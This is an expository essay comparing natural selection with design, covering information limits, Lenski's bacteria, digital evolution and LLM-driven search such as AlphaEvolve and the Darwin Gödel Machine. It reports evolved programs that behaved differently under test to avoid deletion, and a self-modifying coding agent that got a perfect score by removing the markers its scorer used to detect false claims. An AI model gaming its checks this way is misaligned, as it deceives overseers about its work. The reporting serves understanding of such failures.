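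The physicist David MacKay disagreed in 1999. He imagined a genome of G positions, each either good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. If G is 10,000 and the genomes start out random, the average individual has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half averages about 5,040. If the survivors reproduce without sex, their offspring are near copies, most of the useful variation is soon gone, and further progress depends on new mutations, which add about one bit per generation. Sexual reproduction restores the spread by shuffling the survivors' genes, so the next generation can gain another 40 or so. With sex, the gain is on the order of √G bits per generation, which would be about 10,000 for a genome of a hundred million bits.

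Worden calls the assumption of additive fitness absurd. Proteins fold in ways that depend on the whole sequence, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. The objection about products is weaker than it looks, because MacKay's selection uses only the ranking of individuals, and a product gives the same ranking as the sum of its factors' logarithms. The objection that some parts are useless without each other is stronger, because shuffling can break up the combinations that fitness depends on.

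The same dispute arose over Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which took one bit per generation as the limit for mammals and combined it with the rule of thumb "one mutation, one death", meaning that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. With one copying error per hundred million letters, selection could then maintain at most a hundred million meaningful letters (25 megabytes) out of the three billion in the human genome. Yudkowsky wrote a program to check the argument, and the results did not match. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a note to the essay withdrawing his calculation, but not the general view that selection gains information slowly.

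One death can remove several harmful mutations, and the mistake was to assume it removes only one. Suppose the average individual carries 100 harmful mutations. In a sexual population some carry 90 and others 110, and if selection removes the worse half, the survivors carry about 8 fewer on average. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports more generally that, with a mutation rate of μ per gene, selection can maintain about 1/μ genes without sex but as many as 1/μ² with free recombination. At mammalian error rates, the second number is far larger than the number of genes in any genome.

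The most general treatment is by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They count information as the difference between where a population would probably end up with selection and where it would end up without it. In a population of N individuals, the gain per generation is at most

k × N × C

where C measures how much fitness varies and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Earlier bounds lacked the factor N. They came from models in which selection acts strongly enough to decide the outcome by force, which is wasteful, since much of the effort goes into how fast a variant spreads and not into which one wins. Weak selection on many genes can gain up to N times as much for the same variation in fitness. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, Hledík and colleagues found that selection barely biased any single gene,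 at 0.088 bits each, but held 88 bits in the trait that the genes jointly controlled.

Their bound would let selection specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, or 600 bits per generation. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was surely strong and some of its gains would have been lost when conditions changed. One bit per generation is therefore a fair estimate for simple cases without sex, but not a law of nature. How much information real species gain is unknown, and biologists have not agreed on what to count. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes another measure, based on how much we can learn about an environment by examining the organisms in it.

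### Local peaks and old body plans

All these calculations assume that an improvement is available. On a fitness landscape, a *local peak* is a genotype that any single mutation would make less fit. A higher peak may exist nearby, but selection will not take a population through the valley of less fit genotypes between them. Chance sometimes carries a small population across.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box, shows how this affects anatomy. It leaves the vagus nerve in the chest, and on the left side it passes under the aorta, the main artery from the heart, before climbing back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve runs directly to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that supply them. As the descendants of fish acquired necks, the heart moved down into the chest and the artery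 pulled the nerve with it. Lengthening the nerve by a millimetre was always a small change, while moving it to the other side of the artery would have meant rebuilding the embryo. In roughly one person in a hundred, the artery on the right side develops abnormally and the right-hand nerve goes straight to the voice box, and this direct route works well.

The vertebrate retina, with its nerves in front of the light-sensitive cells, is a more disputed example. The light-sensitive cells need contact with the tissue behind them, which renews their pigment and brings them oxygen. Kristian Franze and colleagues reported in 2007 that long cells running through the retina guide light past the nerve layers like optical fibres. *Is Our Retina Really Upside Down?* (Baden and Nilsson, 2022) argues that the arrangement also saves space in small eyes. These are good reasons not to call the retina badly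 made, but it still has a blind spot, unlike the octopus eye, whose nerves lie behind the light-sensitive cells. The retina is better evidence that selection modifies inherited structures than that it produces poor ones.

### Problems that are hard for selection

Computer scientists have asked whether some improvements are out of reach even when there is no fitness valley to cross. In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant treated evolution as a restricted kind of learning. An organism has a rule for responding to its circumstances, mutation produces variants of the rule, and the only feedback is how well each variant does overall. A rule is *evolvable* if the number of generations and the population size that selection needs do not become unmanageably large as the problem grows.

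Under simplifying assumptions, selection can quickly find a rule such as "respond when all of these conditions hold", because each improvement to the list raises the score. With other rules it fails completely. Suppose there are 40 conditions, each equally likely to be present or absent, and the right response is to act when an odd number of a certain subset are present. An organism that has the subset exactly right always responds correctly, but one that has it wrong by even a single condition is correct half the time, no better than chance. Since a nearly right subset scores no better than any other wrong one, selection can only try the trillion or so possible subsets blindly. A person who could inspect individual cases could write each one as an equation and solve the problem with little more than 40 of them, but selection depends only on the total score across cases.

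*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that a population may be unable to reach even a local fitness peak in a reasonable time. Biologists had usually assumed that populations reach one fairly soon, which is true when the effects of mutations are simple enough. But when the benefit of one mutation depends on others, the number of steps selection takes to reach a peak can grow exponentially with the number of genes, even if the landscape has only one peak and an uphill path leads to it from everywhere. On some more rugged landscapes, no evolutionary process could find a local peak in a reasonable time, if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true. These are worst cases, and the proofs do not show how common they are in nature.

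More speculatively, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that two steps in the history of life were intrinsically hard: the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and the genetic code itself specifies that machinery, so the two have to become stable together. They also discuss a rival account by Mills and colleagues, in which no step was especially improbable and the timing depended on when the Earth's environment became suitable. It is hard to choose between the two accounts with evidence from only one planet.

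### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single cell, each in its own flask with a little glucose to live on. Every day since then, with some interruptions, he and his successors have moved 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample. The frozen bacteria remain alive, so the researchers can thaw an ancestor and make it compete against its descendants. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

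After 50,000 generations, the populations grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor in direct competition, and more than half of that gain came in the first 10,000 generations. Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), found that a curve that keeps rising ever more slowly fitted the data better than one that levels off at a maximum. When they fitted the rising curve to the early data alone, it predicted the later data well. Tens of thousands of generations did not exhaust the available improvements, even in an environment as simple as a flask of sugar water. We would expect this from Kaznatcheev's long uphill paths, although a large stock of small improvements would produce much the same pattern.

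The flasks also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. Around generation 31,500, one of the twelve populations began to feed on it and became several times as dense. None of the others has done so. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted that population from samples frozen at different dates. The ability did not evolve in trillions of cells from the ancestor or the first 15,000 generations, but it evolved again in some of the later samples. Some change before generation 20,000 must have made this possible. Later work found that the ability arose through an accidental duplication that put a transporter gene next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

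Each population had gone through billions of mutations by then, enough to try nearly every single-letter change many times. The delay therefore reflects how hard it is for selection to find a combination of mutations. It also reflects the conditions, because selection can find a trait much faster when the environment rewards it more strongly. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* within 100 generations, and sometimes in as few as 12, by giving the bacteria little else to eat.

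### A landscape with 514 peaks

Until recently, nobody could check how often real populations get stuck on local peaks, because measuring a fitness landscape means building and testing every variant. Andrei Papkou and colleagues did this for a small part of a landscape in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They made nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations of nine DNA letters in a gene that *E. coli* needs, and measured how well each version grew in an antibiotic that targets the gene's product.

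The landscape had 514 peaks, but a population could reach the highest ones from many starting points by paths on which every step was an improvement. The usual reasoning is that with so many peaks, a population would nearly always stop on a mediocre one. The result shows that counting peaks is a poor way to judge how well selection can search. Chance still mattered a good deal, because the same starting point often led to several different peaks. The result does not contradict Kaznatcheev, whose exponentially long paths appear only as the number of interacting letters grows. This landscape covered only nine of the gene's about 480 letters.

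### Surprises in computers

Selection also works on programs, where it often finds things the programmer did not expect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020) collects examples from dozens of researchers. In one, researchers wanted a six-legged robot to walk even with damaged legs, so they evolved gaits in simulation that used each foot as little as possible. They assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows.

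In another case, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their speed. Some swam or walked, as he had hoped, but others were tall and stiff and fell over, which counted as moving fast.

Charles Ofria wanted to prevent his self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The programs that spread did not copy themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, so they weren't deleted. When Ofria made the test inputs match the ordinary ones, the programs that spread sped up their copying only some of the time, at random, and so passed the test by luck often enough to persist.

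These are anecdotes, and people remember the runs that surprised them better than the ones that got nowhere. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that undirected search only makes feeble versions of what a person would design. Variation and deletion got around Ofria's test twice, even though he understood his system very well.

### Stupid, but working

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky argues that the wonder of evolution is that it works at all, not how well it works. He compares it with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon because she can plan them together. He is right that evolution is inefficient by that standard. It can try nearly every single-letter change many times over and still need 31,500 generations to move a gene next to the right switch, and Valiant's example shows that for some problems,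 searching longer would not help.

Other parts of his case are weaker. He jokes about a planner who waits through 768 rounds of testing to adopt a 3 per cent improvement, but a large population tests many changes at once, and in Lenski's flasks 768 generations take less than four months. Bacteria regularly pass genes between species, including genes for antibiotic resistance, so his point that fox evolution cannot copy an invention from snake evolution does not extend to them. His claim that we can calculate "exactly how stupid" evolutions are is too strong. We can do so for a single mutation in a large population, but when he tried the next day to do it for a whole genome with sexual reproduction, his own program gave a different answer.

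## What foresight adds to trial and error

Engineering and evolution both produce variants, keep the ones that work better, and start the next round from those. An engineer can also predict how a variant will perform before anyone builds it, which changes all the other steps.

| Step | Undirected search | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing a variant | Copying errors and reshuffled genes, whether or not they will help | Changes that somebody expects to help |
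| Predicting its effect | Nothing corresponds to this | Calculation, simulation, past experience |
| Testing it | Every variant has to live or die | The designer builds only the promising ones |
| Keeping it | It must do well enough now | The designer can keep a poor version because it has promise |
| Passing it on | Mostly to offspring in the same lineage | To anyone who can follow the drawings |

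### What a designer can skip

Even poor predictions can save a lot of testing. Suppose one variant in a thousand is an improvement. Blind testing then takes a thousand trials, on average, to find one. Now suppose a designer tests only the variants her model selects, and it selects 90 per cent of the improvements but also 5 per cent of the failures. She tests about 51 variants in every thousand and needs about 57 tests for each improvement. About 98 per cent of the variants she tests still fail, but she finds improvements nearly eighteen times as fast.

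A designer can also make several changes at once, even if the intermediate stages would be useless or fatal. In evolution, if an improvement needs three particular changes to an organism's DNA, and any one or two of them alone would be fatal, all three mutations have to occur in the same birth. With one error per hundred million letters, the chance is one in 10²⁴. *Where Guesses Come From* (Stein and Lipton, 1989) makes the same point about wings, which depend on far too many genes to have appeared in one step. Biologists explain such organs by *preadaptation*, in which an earlier structure spread because it was useful for something else. For example, half a wing may have helped its owner to trap insects, though it was no use for flying.

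For the same reason, a designer can cross a valley between two fitness peaks. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930, but no aircraft flew with one of his engines until 1941. For most of that time propeller engines were better for every practical purpose, and selection on present performance would have eliminated the jet. Whittle and his backers continued because he had calculated that a jet would do better at high speed and altitude.

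Designers can also borrow from any lineage, whereas a useful mammalian gene has almost no chance of reaching a bacterium unaided. In 1978 researchers put DNA coding for human insulin into *E. coli*, which then produced the hormone.

All these advantages depend on the designer's model being roughly right. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected suppressing the beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this prediction. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in the trial's 1991 results, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two such drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

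A wrong model can be worse than none. If the designer's model in the first example had rejected every real improvement, she would never have found one, while blind testing would still have succeeded once in a thousand trials. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* describes selection as evaluating variants by their actual consequences, without modeling expected ones. Selection therefore avoids this kind of error, but somebody or something has to suffer the consequences.

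### Is thinking itself trial and error?

The psychologist Donald Campbell rejected the assumption, made in the comparison so far, that prediction and selection are different kinds of process. In 1960 he proposed that creative thought is a process of *blind variation and selective retention*, in which a thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them mentally and keeps the successful ones. Looking back on this work in *On the Conflicts Between Biological and Social Evolution* (1975), he called the process "the only and all-purpose explanation" of how one system comes to fit another.

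His main argument, which Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes, is that anyone who goes beyond existing knowledge cannot yet know which direction is right, and so has to try things that may fail. On this view, an engineer's foresight is the stored result of earlier trials.

The usual objection is that people don't guess blindly. A scientist's hypotheses, unlike mutations, are clearly related to her problem. Stein and Lipton remark that if conjectures were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually come up with ideas about asteroids and not steroids.

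They reply to the objection in two ways. The first is that many failed guesses are hidden. A scientist may have rejected ideas unconsciously, forgotten them, or invented a good reason afterwards for a lucky guess. They compare this to a confidence trick that Dennett describes. The trickster writes to 1,024 gamblers, telling half of them that one team will win and half that it will lose. He then drops those who received the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five weeks, 32 people have received five correct predictions in a row and don't know how many wrong ones he sent to others.

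Hidden guesses could hardly account for something as complicated as Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so Stein and Lipton add that *heuristics*, or rules that narrow the search, guide many guesses. A chemist puzzled by one compound, for example, looks first at how similar compounds behave. Her rule may have come from another rule, and that from a third, but Stein and Lipton argue that the series has to end either in something innate or in a blind guess that worked. Heuristics are therefore like the half-wing, which was useful for one thing before it became useful for another. They don't count innate rules as support for Campbell merely because blind biological evolution produced them, since his theory would then be true even of creatures that were born with all their beliefs and never made a guess.

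This explains how guided thinking could have come from unguided thinking, but it does not show that the chemist's present search is blind. Wherever her rule came from, it saves her from testing thousands of irrelevant compounds. The evidence for the hidden guesses is also thin, because nobody observed them. *The trial-and-error method* gives a more modest version of the claim, which seems right: the success of Darwin's theory proves that blind variation is sufficient for evolution, not that it is necessary.

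Part of the dispute is about the word "blind". Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, admits that he himself had misled people by equating it with "random", which Campbell never did. He now treats sight as a matter of degree. Let *p* be the probability that an idea occurs to someone at once, *u* how useful it turns out to be, and *v* how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

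sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

An idea that comes immediately, works perfectly and was certain to work has a sightedness of 1 and a creativity of 0. An idea that was unlikely to occur (p = 0.1), works well (u = 0.9) and was only an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.05 for sightedness and 0.41 for creativity.

Campbell's conclusion that a highly creative idea cannot be highly sighted follows mostly from how these terms are defined. The measure also gives a sightedness of zero to any idea that turns out to be useless, however carefully someone reasoned towards it. The doctors who prescribed the heart drugs did have a model, but it was mistaken.

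Gabora (2013) objects to the other half of the theory, selection. Simonton had treated Picasso's sketches for his painting *Guernica* as variants from which the painter selected. But each sketch changed the standards by which Picasso judged the next one, so Gabora argues that they were never rivals in a single generation. A defender could point out that fitness in nature also changes as a population changes. However, a sketch, unlike a mutation, is often a response to what was wrong with the previous one.

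Campbell was therefore right that foresight has limits. Where existing knowledge gives no guidance, designers can only try things, and most of them fail, as 98 per cent of the variants did in the example above. Designers differ from evolution in needing fewer trials.

### When an evolved solution deserves trust

If foresight often fails, a solution that survived long selection may be better than one somebody reasoned out. Campbell used this argument to defend religious and moral traditions against his fellow psychologists. People borrow customs from more successful groups, and conquest and conversion spread some customs at the expense of others. Over hundreds of generations, this could produce "a tradition wiser than any of the persons transmitting it".

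The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known example of such a tradition in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that feeds hundreds of millions of people, but its bitter varieties release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon process bitter manioc over several days. They scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them.

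Boiling manioc roots removes most of the bitter taste and prevents vomiting, but it can leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis after months or years. Someone who boiled the roots and skipped the other steps of the Amazonian method would see her family eat the food without apparent harm, and would reasonably conclude that those steps were a waste of time. If the family became ill later, few people would think to blame the manioc. Henrich adds that the Portuguese took the plant to West Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in Africa.

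Something close to this experiment happened in what was then Zaire. Around 1990, Thorkild Tylleskär and colleagues studied konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs, and linked it to families who had shortened the soaking of their manioc from about three days to one so they could sell more. This supports Henrich's point about shortcuts, though it also means that people in the region already had a method that worked.

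The manioc case shows that people can follow an excellent procedure without understanding it, and that a short experiment can mislead. It is weaker evidence that selection among customs created the procedure, because nobody recorded its origin. Some steps may have come from people who noticed things their descendants have forgotten.

Campbell asked only for "grudging, skeptical respect" for tradition. He thought that selection among customs needs hundreds of years of fairly steady conditions, and that it works best when each group is a small part of the others' environment. He doubted that it works on modern nations, which are so few and so large that a change in one alters the conditions for all. People who hand on a tradition without understanding it cannot tell which parts are useless, so they hand those on too. Even the useful parts are adapted to the past. Campbell thought, for example,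 that modern weapons had made military patriotism dangerous, though it had once been useful to every group that had it.

*Optimisation*, an essay on the difference between selection and prediction, suggests estimating how much selection has probably gone into a tradition that nobody can justify before scrapping it. A way of preparing a staple food that thousands of families have used for centuries deserves more caution than an office procedure from last year.

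Even a good tradition can be improved. The chemist Howard Bradbury found that if people mix manioc flour with water and leave it spread thinly for a few hours, most of the remaining cyanide escapes. New cases of konzo stopped appearing in the first Congolese villages to try this. Bradbury found the method because he knew what the poison was and could measure it, which no earlier manioc processor could do.

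### Three reasons an evolved trait might be improvable

In 2008, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg turned this sort of reasoning into a test for drugs and other attempts to enhance human beings. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* explains that the test begins by asking why, if the change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way, a question that has three kinds of good answer.

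*Changed trade-offs* means that the trait evolved for conditions that no longer hold. Judging a danger by how easily you can remember an example was sensible when every story about a lion came from a neighbouring band, but it works badly when the news reports a single shark attack to 300 million people.

*Value discordance* means that selection favoured something other than what we want. For example, an inflated self-opinion may help a person impress others and so leave offspring, but someone who cares about the truth would be better off without it.

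*Evolutionary restrictions* refers to improvements that we can make but selection could not. Writing greatly helps memory, for example, but no mutation was going to give people bodies that could produce ink and store erasable notes.

A reader's comment on the same essay describes a hormone supplement that makes men in their sixties feel younger and stronger, and we can apply the test to it. The body already makes such hormones and could presumably make more, so evolutionary restrictions are not a convincing explanation for why it doesn't. Changed trade-offs are more promising, because extra muscle needs extra food, which was often scarce in the past and is now cheap in rich countries. Value discordance is the strongest explanation. Few of our ancestors lived to sixty, and those who did had few children still to come, so strength at that age added little to fitness, though a man of sixty may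 value it very much.

The supplement therefore passes the test, but this shows only that the challenge has a plausible answer. The hormone might still encourage tumours or strain the heart, harms that would also have had little effect on selection at that age. Another commenter, who had written half a thesis on the heuristic, thought its main fault was relying on a trait's history when what matters is how the trait works. That criticism is fair if a doctor can find out how the trait works. The test is most useful when nobody yet can, because it identifies which proposals need a better explanation before anyone takes the risk.

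### Programs that propose and scorers that select

Prediction and selection are easy to combine. A dog breeder predicts which parents will have good puppies and then selects among the puppies. Since 2023 researchers have built systems that combine the two in a more thorough way, with a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, supplying the variants. The loop has five steps:

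1. A person writes a starting program and a scorer, which is another program that measures how well a candidate does.
2. The system picks one or more earlier programs from a store, usually favouring those with high scores.
3. The language model receives these programs with their scores and writes a changed version.
4. The system runs the new version, and the scorer grades it.
5. The new version goes into the store if it is good enough or different enough, and the loop starts again.

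The third step differs most from mutation. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so its changes are far more likely than random ones to run and to improve the program. It can also alter many lines together or borrow a method from another field. Its changes are still often wrong, and the scorer removes those that are.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a scheduling rule that, according to Google, recovers 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing capacity. The results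 were clearly worse when the model had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes. They were also worse with a weaker language model, so both the accumulation of successes and the model's ability contributed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), applies the loop to the program that does the improving. Each variant is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. An agent rewrites this code to produce a new agent, which then takes a programming test. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second test, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the changes to the code around it.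 Newer models do far better without any such search.

The system also keeps agents that score worse than their parents and sometimes builds new agents from them. The best agent descended from some of these weaker agents, and a version of the system that built only on its latest agent did worse. Keeping the weaker agents let the search pass through lower-scoring designs to reach better ones, without anyone predicting what those designs would lead to.

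Newer systems work on a larger scale. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) mention AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly modifies its own code. They also describe OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents explored different approaches at once, shared what they found, and reached a proposed solution to a famous open problem about these equations in roughly 88 hours. It said the agents then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

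A proof checker is unusually strict, and most scorers are easier to satisfy in the wrong way. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers the scorer used to detect false claims.

### How much faster is directed adaptation?

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation in one mathematical model. Every individual takes one of two actions. In each generation one action succeeds for everybody who took it, while those who took the other leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of a lineage takes it, the lineage's long-run growth falls short of the best possible by

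p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation. The loss is zero when f = p. A lineage that always takes the more successful action dies out the first time that action fails, so it does best to divide its members in proportion to the odds.

Now suppose that *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone still behaves as if it were 0.4, which reduces growth by about 8 per cent per generation, but one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. The time the population takes to remove 99 per cent of this loss depends on how quickly the gap between actual and best behaviour shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size, because near the optimum the loss depends on the square of that gap.

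With *Darwinian* adaptation, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the rare adapted lineage has to take over. It gains on the other lineage by about 8 per cent per generation, so it needs over 110 generations to reach half the population. Removing 99 per cent of the loss takes 145 generations on average.

With *Lamarckian* adaptation, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. If each generation closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap, about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 generations, since 0.9²² is about 0.1.

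With *agent-directed* adaptation, individuals also generate variants of their own behaviour, keep the best one, and then learn from it. In the main example, each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. One variant per generation reduces the time to 6.2 generations, and ten reduce it to 3.9.

These numbers depend on assumptions that favour the agents. Every variant moves in the right direction, and an outside evaluator always identifies the one closest to the optimum, while Darwinian adaptation gets no new mutations. The model therefore shows how much good foresight would help, but it does not measure how good anyone's foresight is. The ranking can also change if learning is slow. When learning closes only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations, which is longer than selection takes without any learning. This happens because slow learning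 makes the old lineage slightly better, which is enough to stop the adapted lineage from taking over.

Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with the wrong target, which scores variants highest when they are closest to 0.5, although the best behaviour is 0.6. Search then takes the lineage to 0.5 as quickly as it would have taken it to 0.6, and generating more variants only gets it there sooner. The lineage is then perfect by the evaluator's standard, but it still loses about 2 per cent of growth per generation. Selection depends on actual offspring, so it continues to favour the rare lineage that behaves correctly. But that lineage's advantage is now only a quarter of what it was, and it needs about 450 generations to reach half the population, roughly four times as long as if the other lineage had never improved.

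## Whether selection produces rational decision-makers

Selection produced people who can predict and plan, and it favours rationality to the extent that better decision-makers leave more descendants. But it favours whatever behaviour raised fitness in the past, which can differ from what economists and philosophers call rational behaviour in its aims, its consistency and the beliefs behind it.

### Executing adaptations

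Tooby and Cosmides wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An *adaptation-executer* acts on inherited dispositions that once raised fitness, without aiming at fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates this with taste. If taste adjusted to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. This doesn't happen, because human taste evolved where calories were scarce and still works as it did then.

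Symons argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) that calling a trait an adaptation makes a claim about the past. Tooby and Cosmides reach the same conclusion in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). They argue that when an animal behaves in a way that raises its fitness, it does so because selection shaped its dispositions earlier and present conditions resemble the earlier ones in the respects that matter.

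A chess program only executes instructions, but we can also accurately describe it as trying to win. That description helps predict how it will play in new conditions, because a good program still plays to win in a position that nobody has ever seen. Describing human beings as trying to maximize their fitness is less predictive, because in new conditions they often stop doing what would raise it. Few men compete to donate to sperm banks, for example, although a donor can father dozens of children with very little effort or expense.

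### Why tastes, and not a wish for descendants

Selection could apparently have avoided such failures by producing people who wanted descendants and worked out how to get them. In *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (2011), the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson explain why it didn't by looking at what a person can and can't easily learn. She can see which fruit is ripe today and where the lion is, which no inherited rule could specify in advance. But she can't easily discover how fruit or lions affect the number of her descendants, because children are few and arrive late, and luck has a large effect on how many survive.

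Suppose one diet gives people an average of 4 surviving children and another gives 4.4, with the usual random variation around each average. To tell which diet is better with reasonable confidence, someone would have to compare about 210 people on each. No one can learn this from their own life, but selection acts on thousands of lives in every generation, so a taste for the better diet can spread even if no one notices that it helps.

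A taste for ripe fruit combines the two kinds of information, because the individual inherits the sense that ripe fruit is worth having and works out how to get it. Fixed behaviour would be too rigid for a changing world, and a desire only for descendants would leave people guessing about nearly everything. In 2006 Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels showed that tastes for intermediate things such as food, warmth and status help only because people don't fully understand how their actions affect reproduction. If they did, a desire for descendants alone would do best.

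Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* also gives a historical reason. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan. When planning evolved, using it to get the existing rewards was a relatively small change, whereas rebuilding the whole brain around reproduction would have been a very large one. Yudkowsky thinks a creature that cared only about reproduction, and was born knowing what promotes it, is possible in principle. The two explanations are compatible, but Robson and Samuelson's is more general because it would apply even to a brain that someone designed from scratch, if the designer could not give it a full understanding of what leads to descendants.

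Tastes of this kind can persist even when satisfying them no longer leads to reproduction. People who use contraception still want sex, for example, and writers on AI often cite this as evidence about how trained systems will turn out.

### When a whole lineage faces the same weather

Even a creature that pursued offspring directly might not prevail, because maximising expected offspring can be the wrong strategy for a lineage. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012) shows this with animals that must nest either in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny year, each animal in the valley has three offspring and those on the plateau have none. In a rainy year, the valley floods, so animals there have no offspring and each animal on the plateau has three. Three years in four are sunny.

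An animal that nests in the valley has 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 expected offspring, and one that nests on the plateau has 0.75. Always nesting in the valley therefore maximises expected offspring. But a lineage whose members all nest in the valley ends in the first rainy year.

Now suppose that a fraction *f* of a large lineage chooses A and the rest choose B. The lineage multiplies by 3f in a sunny year and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Growth compounds, so over many years, three quarters of them sunny, the lineage multiplies on average by

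g(f) = (3f)^0.75 × (3(1 − f))^0.25

in each generation. This is its long-run growth rate. To find the best *f*, we can take the logarithm, which has its maximum at the same point:

log g = log 3 + 0.75 log f + 0.25 log(1 − f)

The slope is zero when 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75. The growth rate is then 3 × 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25, or about 1.71. The last column of the table shows a lineage of ten founders over twenty generations, five of them rainy.

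| Share choosing A | Expected offspring per animal | Long-run growth per generation | Size after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.05 | 0.85 | fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 33,000 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1.71 | 455,000 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 | 72,000 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |

The always-A lineage can take a while to fail. In Brennan and Lo's simulation, the lineage happened to get thirteen sunny generations in a row and grew from ten animals to nearly sixteen million, 42 times as many as a 75 per cent lineage would have had after the same weather. It died out when it rained in the fourteenth generation.

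The result depends on all the animals having the same weather. If the weather at each nest were independent, about three quarters of the A-choosers would succeed every year. The lineage would then multiply by 3 × (0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)), which is greatest when everyone chooses A. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends the model to AI agents and uses odds of 80 per cent. The best proportion choosing A is then 80 per cent when the risk is always shared, about 88 per cent when it is shared half the time, and 97 per cent when it is shared a tenth of the time.

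The result also depends on wrong choices being fatal. If animals that chose wrongly had half an offspring each on average, the best share choosing A would be 85 per cent, by the general formula in Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). If they had one offspring each, always choosing A would be best. According to the same paper, the members of a lineage must also choose separately. If they all followed a single coin toss each year, all their nests would still be in one place, and sooner or later the lineage would lose them all.

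Plants face risks of this kind. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen used nearly the same mathematics to explain why some seeds of desert annuals stay dormant even after good rain. If all the seeds sprouted together, a single drought could kill the whole lineage.

### Is probability matching irrational?

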